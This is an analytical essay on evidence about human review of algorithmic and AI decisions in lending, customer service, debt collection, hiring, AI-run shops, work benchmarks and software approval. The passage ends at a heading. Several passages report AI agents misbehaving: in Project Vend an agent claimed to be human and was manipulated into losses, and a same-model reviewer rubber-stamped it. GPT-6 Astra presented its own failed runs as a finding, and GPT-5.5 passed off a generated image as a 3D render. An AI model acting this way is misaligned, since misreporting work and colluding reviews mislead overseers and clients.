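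Random assignment avoids most of the selective-labels problem. Both sides drew from the same mix of applicants and each side's results came from its own choices, so nobody had to guess how rejected borrowers would have behaved. Indarte would still have liked data on the rejected applicants, to check that the two groups started out alike. However, the 10.2% figure measures profit per dollar lent, which a lender can raise by turning away borrowers who are profitable but below average. The machine's higher rates may also have lost it some bids. Total profit per application would better measure the firm's gain.

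The experiment also had no group in which people reviewed the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm alone beat people working without it, which is good evidence for replacing the underwriters' decisions. But the experiment didn't test whether a firm that already has the algorithm should keep a human reviewer.

Liu (2022) similarly found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender, according to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Yet Khoei finds that lenders still vary considerably in how much of their underwriting they automate.

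### Bargaining over car-loan rates

Another study of car lending appears at first to favour human judgement. Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) describes how Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin analysed pricing records from a major car lender that let local salespeople depart from its list prices. The salespeople's price changes raised profit by about 10% over what the list prices would have earned.

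The researchers then estimated what the lender could have earned by using the information behind its list prices to set a separate, optimised price for each market. Profit could have been up to 27% higher than with the salespeople's discretion. If the list prices earned $100, discretion earned about $110 and optimised prices might have earned as much as $140. The salespeople were therefore outperforming poorly set prices. A firm that tests human discretion against a crude price list may conclude that it needs its negotiators, when better central prices would have raised profit more.

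But nobody charged the optimised prices, and 27% is the top of the range. Pricing has its own version of the selective-labels problem, because a lender sees whether customers accepted the rate on offer but not whether they would have accepted another. When salespeople quote higher rates to keen customers, the records make high rates seem to deter customers less than they do. The study tried to correct for this with a control function, a statistical method that treats the part of each price the recorded facts can't explain as a clue to what the salesperson knew. This is reasonable, but it provides much weaker evidence than charging the optimised prices to a random half of customers would.

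### More discretion over a credit model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, address human review more directly, through a randomised trial with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to a service whose neural network scores each customer's likelihood of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. In late 2018 the service gave half of the firms a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it when they had private information. The other half saw the recommendation as a fixed number.

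Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among firms with the slider than among firms without it. Late payments here (the study's term is "defaults") are bills that went from current to as much as 30 days overdue. An outside credit score for customers of the firms with the slider also rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. For public companies, and for private ones with a social media presence, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Among customers with many other suppliers, discretion made payment worse, perhaps because firms knowingly took more risk to win their business. Orders rose by 68% more for firms with the slider, but two months of discretion probably did not cause so large a difference. Total credit hardly changed,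 and the order data rely partly on customers' own projections.

Selective labels matter less here because the trial mostly changed how much credit existing customers received, not whether they received any. Costello and colleagues treated a customer's disappearance from the records as a refusal and found much the same results. But the firms without the slider weren't fully automated. Some could already depart from the recommendation, with or without a manager's approval, and actual credit differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The trial therefore compares some discretion with more discretion, and Costello and colleagues say they didn't set out to test whether people or machines perform better. One of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

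Human review helped with obscure companies, and the car-parts merchants did best on new products. Together, these findings are decent evidence that people add most where the system has little information. They give firms a reason to have a person review obscure companies and let the system decide the rest.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, had loan officers decide on applications until 2020 and an AI system decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, newly hired officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation and interviewing the applicant for about half an hour. Chen and colleagues studied about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024.

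| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers improved on the AI's estimated profit in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount lent because a few of their decisions were very bad. Their changes lost at least 27% of the loan in the worst 1% of cases and gained at least 11% in the best 1%. This suggests that human review can cause rare, large losses as well as prevent them.

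The 0.5% is not a reliable measure of the cost of abandoning full automation. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, but the main calculation credits the AI with the profit from making them on its terms. The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have repaid just as well at the AI's higher rates. The sample excludes applications that the AI approved and the officers refused, so the calculation omits any losses the officers prevented by refusing them. This is a severe case of the selective-labels problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what would have happened under the AI's recommendations.

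The company ended full automation because the AI was rejecting so many applicants that the business stopped growing as planned, not because of a run of bad loans. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Loan officers enabled the company to lend more, but it is unknown whether loosening the AI's approval threshold would have worked as well.

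The study's findings on when officers help are more convincing, because errors in the estimated profit are less likely to distort that comparison. Officers did better when their notes contained facts the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, late on Fridays when weekly targets were due, and during the busiest hours. Limits on attention and expertise, such as fatigue or an unfamiliar industry, explained more of the variation than either the officers' private information or their personal ties and targets.

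In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on how many of their loans defaulted. After that, private information became more valuable and personal connections less harmful, but fatigue and complexity did more damage. The better incentives apparently made the job more demanding, so a firm that introduces them may also need to give each officer fewer cases.

### Prompting reviewers to disagree

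Firms can also change how loan officers treat the AI's advice. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that firms can reduce rubber-stamping, but because the experiment compared two kinds of human review, it doesn't establish that the more sceptical officers made better decisions than the AI working alone.

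People working with an algorithm find it hard to outperform the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone and the two together. The combination performed best in only 16. In the paper's own online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from differently designed algorithms. The best design aimed to influence people only where they were unsure, and people using it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. However, the participants did not face the commissions and weekly targets that seem to have distorted decisions at the two lenders.

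## Trials of AI agents that deal with people directly

In the pricing, hiring and lending studies, each algorithm produced a single price, score or recommendation, which a person could judge before it took effect. An AI agent that talks to customers makes a new decision with every message, too many for a person to approve one by one. The practical alternative is exception-based review, in which a person takes over when something goes wrong. By then the customer may already be annoyed, so the reviewer has to repair the conversation as well as correct the error.

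### Supervised agents at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an AI customer service agent supervised by its workers on its Taobao marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse the trial, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI agent alongside their usual work, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The paper compares how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the trial.

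The agent could take only standardised problems, which made up about 6% of chats. It identified the problem from the order records and chat history, asked the customer questions, and proposed a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. A worker was responsible for each of these chats and could take it over at any time. Workers typically had about three chats open at once and couldn't watch everything, so two algorithms also monitored each chat. One checked for signs of frustration, and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either could escalate the chat to the worker, who then finished it.

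Taobao's service workers are freelancers who earn a fee per chat. Alibaba multiplied the fee by a quality bonus for chats outside the agent's range, but paid by volume for chats within it, whether the agent or the worker had done the work. A worker who took over a failing chat therefore seems to have earned nothing extra for handling it well.

In the chats open to the agent, conversations became about 15% shorter, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the increase was 2.5 points and significant. The agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. Across all chats, including the 94% that the agent took no part in, conversations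 were about 3% shorter, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

The trial compared supervised AI with people working alone. No group used an unsupervised agent, so the trial can't show what difference the supervision made or whether Alibaba would have gained by dropping it.

### Rescuing technical and emotional failures

Workers took over about 65% of the agent's chats. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and why someone stepped in. They matched each one to a chat that started similarly but that a worker in the other group handled throughout.

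| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Software escalated an emotional problem | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (10% level) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (n.s.) | −0.86 |

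*n.s. = not statistically significant. The table converts the paper's logarithmic estimates of duration into percentages. The paper's text gives the 48% fall as 64.6%.*

Technical escalations tended to come early, while the customer was fairly calm. The worker could then solve the problem much as if the agent had never been involved, although the whole chat took longer. Emotional escalations came later, after frustration had built up, and workers put less effort into them. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and they asked fewer questions and offered weaker solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back. Workers also had no quality bonus, which may also have reduced their effort.

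The difference in effort is small compared with the rating drop of nearly a full point, and some of that drop probably comes from how the study sorts chats. The software escalates a chat as emotional because the customer has become annoyed, but the human chats were matched only on how they began, and many of those customers presumably stayed content. The annoyed customers might have given poor ratings even to a perfectly diligent worker.

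The same caution applies to the case for stepping in early. Workers who took over unprompted usually did so long before the frustration alarm would have sounded, and their chats had better outcomes than the emotional escalations. But they chose which chats to take over and may have picked ones that were easier to save. A firm could test early intervention by making the alarm more sensitive for a random half of its chats, then checking whether this saves enough conversations to justify the extra takeovers.

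The chats that nobody took over are the closest the trial comes to full automation. They took about half as long and led to no more repeat contacts, but customers rated them much lower. They account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication, since it seems to have solved the problems. If so, reviewers who wait for an alarm won't fix this, because these chats never triggered one. The result also overstates the agent's performance, because it excludes every chat in which the software or the worker saw a reason to step in. The trial doesn't show how the agent would have done if left to finish those chats.

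### Why the workers' other chats improved

The agent also affected chats it took no part in. When supervising workers handled the non-standard problems themselves, their chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings 0.09 points higher than they would otherwise have been. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Because the agent did part of the routine work, they apparently had more attention for these chats, and the quality bonus, which applied to them, gave workers a reason to handle them well.

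The improvement was tiny for each customer, but there were enough of these chats to offset the agent's poor ratings in the average. The improvement also depended on Alibaba not changing the number of chats each worker handled at once. A firm that cut staff in proportion after introducing the agent would probably lose this benefit, even if a person still supervised every chat.

### Debt collectors with and without people

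*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese online lender that uses unsupervised AI callers to contact borrowers who have missed a payment. The lender leaves nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers permanently, and passes larger debts to people within six days. Borrowers just below the limit should be much like those just above it, so a sudden change in repayment at the limit measures the difference between AI and human callers.

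The AI callers collected less than the human callers. The gap was about 9% of the overdue amount a month after the missed payment and still around 5% after a year. On small debts, where 5% is about $2 at most, the AI did as well as the human callers after subtracting their pay. On larger debts, the extra money that human callers collected covered their pay. The comparison leaves out the costs of recruiting and training people and of developing the AI.

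The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI callers handled one group for the first five days before people took over, while people handled the other group from the start. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had. People then closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after a month, and the gap was almost as large a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next twelve monthly payments. As with Alibaba's frustrated customers, handing the case to a person only partly reversed the AI's negative effect.

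One reason may be that people feel less bound by what they tell a machine. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise.

These data are from around 2021, when voice agents were much cruder, and not every study agrees. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments in which AI debt collectors outperformed employees by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Those agents did not disclose that they were AI. In a 2019 sales experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, AI callers persuaded borrowers to renew a loan as often as proficient salespeople did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI. Results from undisclosed AI may therefore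 not hold for firms that have to disclose it.

The online lender's data suggest that replacing callers makes sense only where the sums are too small to cover a caller's wages. Like the car lender's data, they include no group in which people checked the AI's work.

### AI interviewers, human hiring decisions

Disclosure did no obvious harm in a newer trial of job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on a trial with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or the applicant's choice of the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before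 deciding whether to offer the job.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did. The retention gain came from more people starting the job, since about 82% of those who started lasted a month in both groups. That still has value, because the extra hires could easily have been worse. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

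The agent seems to have helped by being thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters more often cut interviews short once an applicant seemed unsuitable. But 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to an AI, and technical faults disrupted 7% of the agent's interviews. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because they could do the interview straight away. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who asked for a person.

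Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A recruiter who has just spoken to an applicant already knows what was said. Reading or listening to the AI interview therefore uses up some of the 10 to 20 minutes that the company saves on a full interview.

The recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI, rather than a recruiter, had done the interview. The trial is good evidence for letting an agent gather information on which a person then decides. It did not test letting the agent decide, and the earlier evidence on managers' hiring exceptions is more relevant to that question. The trial also covered only one company recruiting for one kind of job.

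### Shops run by AI agents

A few experiments have given an agent a whole business to run. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, while people restocked the shelves. Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, so *Project Vend* shows what can go wrong but not what the agent gained or lost relative to a person.

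The first phase of Anthropic's trial, in which an agent sold goods to the company's employees, lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent only noted the request. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Some of the trouble came from the employees, who enjoyed provoking it.

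For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a customer record and a display of what each item had cost. It also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because so much changed at once and the employees had begun to tire of haggling.

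Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, to review and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A firm that replaces its human reviewers with another copy of the system they were reviewing should expect the copy to catch few errors.

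People still did some of the reviewing. The agent could not make purchases without going through a person. Employees also stopped it from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 US law on onion futures, and from hiring a guard for less than California's minimum wage. An ordinary shop's customers might not have intervened. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and the machine went bankrupt, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. An agent's error rate can therefore rise sharply once customers learn how to manipulate it, and a trial with well-behaved customers won't reveal this.

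In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to public premises. Its San Francisco store opened in April with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, the agent in charge, hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. By September the store was losing money. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that in August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

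Andon Labs also put a Google Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café staffed by human baristas. In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread in time for the sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the ordering mistakes on the agent's limited memory and hoped that the early losses were mostly set-up costs.

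*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days and was still unprofitable seven months after opening. On many days, the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, before rent, ingredients or the baristas' wages. An agent's running costs can therefore be a significant expense for a small business, though a human manager might also have struggled with so few customers.

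## Whether reviewers accept AI work done without supervision

Each shop experiment followed one agent in one business, so the results may depend heavily on the location and the customers. Researchers can cover many more kinds of work by giving an AI system a complete job, letting it finish alone, and asking a person whether a client or employer would accept the result. The share of work judged unacceptable is a rough estimate of *e*, the error rate a firm would face if it used the work without review.

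### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, including product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The researchers built the index mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the job platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

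The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining work is self-contained with a clear brief, and is probably easier to hand to an AI system than most office jobs.

The AI system receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three graders compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it has to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that design work in particular could meet the listed items and still look unprofessional.

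The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that they agree on which pieces deserve to pass. Nearly everything failed in the first round, and graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. As a partial safeguard, the researchers rechecked every piece the graders had passed.

Each grading took 11.4 minutes on average. A firm's reviewer would probably need longer, because the graders could compare the work with a professional's version of the same job, which a firm would not have.

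### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Less than eight months later it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 it reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in results that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| AI system | Share of projects accepted |
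|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the tests that produced the 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision. A firm that pastes a brief into a chat window can expect a lower acceptance rate than the published rate.

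The scores also count every project equally, regardless of its value. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 out of $143,991). If the newer systems also do better on cheap projects, 41.3% overstates the share of freelance spending they could replace.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI systems' success rate did not fall as the time a professional would need for a job went up. The systems it tested failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. A firm that wants exception-based review therefore can't choose which jobs to check just by how long they would take a person. It needs a record of how the system does on each type of work.

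Even with an acceptance rate of 41.3%, a firm that stopped reviewing AI work across this mix of projects would send its clients unacceptable work nearly six times out of ten.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how close a failure came to passing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, measures partial success on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

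Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would judge an employee on. Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The AI may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and fix the rest.

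In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including newer releases, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm choosing between them on benchmark scores alone would have missed this large difference. No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

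Epoch drops tasks that AI can already do, so "no model on any task" sounds more damning than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The published results therefore cover work that AI hasn't yet mastered, and a firm that makes many basic charts could reasonably be more optimistic.

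### Obvious failures and hidden ones

In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or empty files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some pieces had several of these faults. In one typical case, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Simple software can check that a file opens and that a video is the right length, so a firm could catch many of these failures without paying a reviewer.

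Other faults take skill and time to find. One architecture project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have approved it. Someone had to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture to find the fault.

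Epoch found something similar in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra gave those models too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up would have seen a plausible result and might have acted on it.

In the November round, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. None of these flaws looks like an error on the page. A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice what better work would have contained, so the review is expensive (a high *c*) and the flaws are easy to miss (a low *k*).

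### Using AI to check the work

A firm that replaces expensive expert review with an AI judge may accept work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and human graders accepted 8.3%.

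Even in the best case, where the judge passed every piece by GPT-5.5 that people would have accepted, about two-thirds of the work it passed would have been unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between systems, but it would be a poor last check before work goes to a client.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails because checking a project takes the same skills as doing it, such as operating 3D software. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them less reliable reviewers.

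An AI critic was more useful earlier in the process. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, results improved when a second agent examined each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. A firm can use such a critic to improve the work that reaches its human reviewers, without trusting it to replace them.

### Code that passes its tests

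Programmers can check code more easily than designers can check a drawing, because software can test code automatically. If passing the tests meant the code was acceptable, firms could let AI agents write software with much less human review.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined whether software maintainers would accept code written by AI agents. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written the changes.

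In METR's study, project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. That estimate accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each AI acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

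Experienced reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been good enough for the reviewers' own project. The review was artificial in some ways, since the problems were old and the maintainers didn't have the automated checks they normally use. But they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so many rejections were probably over small points on which reasonable reviewers differ. Some of the AI work that a firm's reviewers reject will be usable too.

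Reviewers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and a firm that released them would have had faulty software. Other rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A firm might accept such code in a tool it plans to use for a month, but regret it in a product its engineers will have to maintain for years. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the style problems.

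Automated tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI points out that the tests in these collections can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific solution. METR found little of this. Maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one of those problems.

METR's agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to how much of a current agent's code maintainers would merge. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

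### Trying AI first and redoing the failures

OpenAI's *GDPval* measures acceptance on shorter tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts from the same occupation compared an AI's work on each task with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from October 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases.

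In the same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues say the gap arises because GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, while the index uses whole projects, many of them visual. A firm should therefore be wary of any single figure for how much work AI can do unsupervised.

GDPval also includes a calculation of the time saved when an expert tries AI first, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time per task is

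**a + r + (1 − p)·h**

where *a* is the time the AI takes, *r* is the time to review its work, *p* is the share of its work that passes, and *h* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone.

Suppose an expert needs 400 minutes for a task and the AI takes 5. Review takes 109 minutes, the average for GDPval's graders, and the expert redoes the half of the AI's work that fails. The expected time per task is 5 + 109 + 0.5 × 400 = 314 minutes, which saves 86 minutes, or about a fifth. If less than 28.5% of the AI's work passed, using it first would take longer than having the expert do the task from the start. A faster AI could save at most 5 more minutes.

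By the same numbers, full automation would take 5 minutes per task instead of 314, but half of the work would be unacceptable. Reviewing and redoing the work therefore takes 309 more minutes per task and prevents a failure in half of the tasks, which comes to 618 minutes for each failure prevented. Full automation is the better choice only if the firm loses less from an unacceptable piece of work than from spending about ten hours of the expert's time. That loss has to include being left without anything usable.

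If 90% of the work passed, preventing one failure would take about 25 hours. That could still be worthwhile where one bad piece of work might lose the firm a client.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right and that a failed draft is worthless. In practice, an expert can often repair a failed draft faster than write a new one, which would make trying AI first more attractive. Errors that the reviewer misses would make it less attractive.

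The cost of running the AI can matter on larger jobs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. With 15.8% of projects accepted and an average freelancer's fee of $633, a firm would avoid about $100 in freelancer fees per project, assuming the accepted projects were averagely priced. A firm that spent the full $150 each time would have lost money even before paying anyone to check the work. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, the avoided fees rise to about $261 per project.

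### Cheaper work of lower quality

All of these tests measure whether the AI's work meets a professional's standard, but a firm cares about profit. Say a professional illustration costs $200 and brings in $300 in sales, a gain of $100. If an AI version costs $10 and brings in $150, the firm gains $140 and is better off using it, even though graders on the Remote Labor Index would count it as a failure.

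Reviewers are most likely to accept unsupervised AI work when the firm would not otherwise have bought the work, such as pictures for an internal newsletter. They are much less likely to accept it when a client has paid for professional work, because one bad delivery can lose the firm both the fee and the client's future business.

Acceptance can also make AI work look better than it is. A grader who spends 11 minutes on a project that took a professional days may miss a wrong measurement in a floor plan, and nobody builds from the plan, which would expose the error. A maintainer who approves a code change doesn't know whether it will cause a breakdown after release. Some firms have found that agents that passed their internal tests later failed with customers. A pass rate also counts a small fault the same as a ruinous one, so it provides almost no information about rare, large losses.

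Published scores go out of date quickly too. A firm that decided in October 2025 to keep AI away from freelance-style projects had good reason to, because AI failed 97.5% of them. By November 2026 the best system was passing over 16 times as many. The firm would do better to retest each type of work whenever it changes models, using its own past jobs and reviewers. Epoch could start automating its basic charts because it had tested them separately, whereas an average across all its tasks would have hidden that they were ready.

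## Approval of software changes and system stability

For over a decade, researchers have surveyed software teams about how they approve changes and how often those changes cause breakdowns after release. The results suggest that approval by people outside the team slows releases without making them safer. But successful teams typically kept peer review and automated tests, so the surveys don't show that a firm should drop review altogether.

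### How a change reaches users

A programmer or an AI agent edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared version. Automated tests run on the proposal. After the merge, software builds a new release and deploys it to production, the live system that customers use. If something breaks, the team can usually roll back to the previous version.

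A person can stop a software change at several points. In peer review, a teammate reads the code before the merge. Some firms also require a manager to sign off on each release. Others send significant changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that may meet only once a week. Under full automation, a change goes live as soon as it passes the automated tests.

Some firms can't fully automate approval, because the payment card industry's security standard and similar rules require someone other than a change's author to approve it. Peer review can meet this requirement with little effort, according to *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey report by DORA, a research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud. DORA rates teams on four measures.

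| Measure | Meaning | Elite teams, 2019 | Low performers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Every one to six months |
| Lead time | Time from committing code to running it in production | Under a day | One to six months |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that degrade service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | A week to a month |

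Teams with a low change failure rate can still have many failures if they release often. Elite teams released 208 times as often as low performers, and each release was a seventh as likely to fail, so they had about 30 times as many failed releases. But they recovered 2,604 times faster, so they spent only about 1% as much time recovering in total. These ratios are very rough because they come from survey answers in broad bands. They also leave out harm that a rollback can't undo, such as the trades that followed Knight Capital's faulty deployment in 2012.

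### Peer review and change boards

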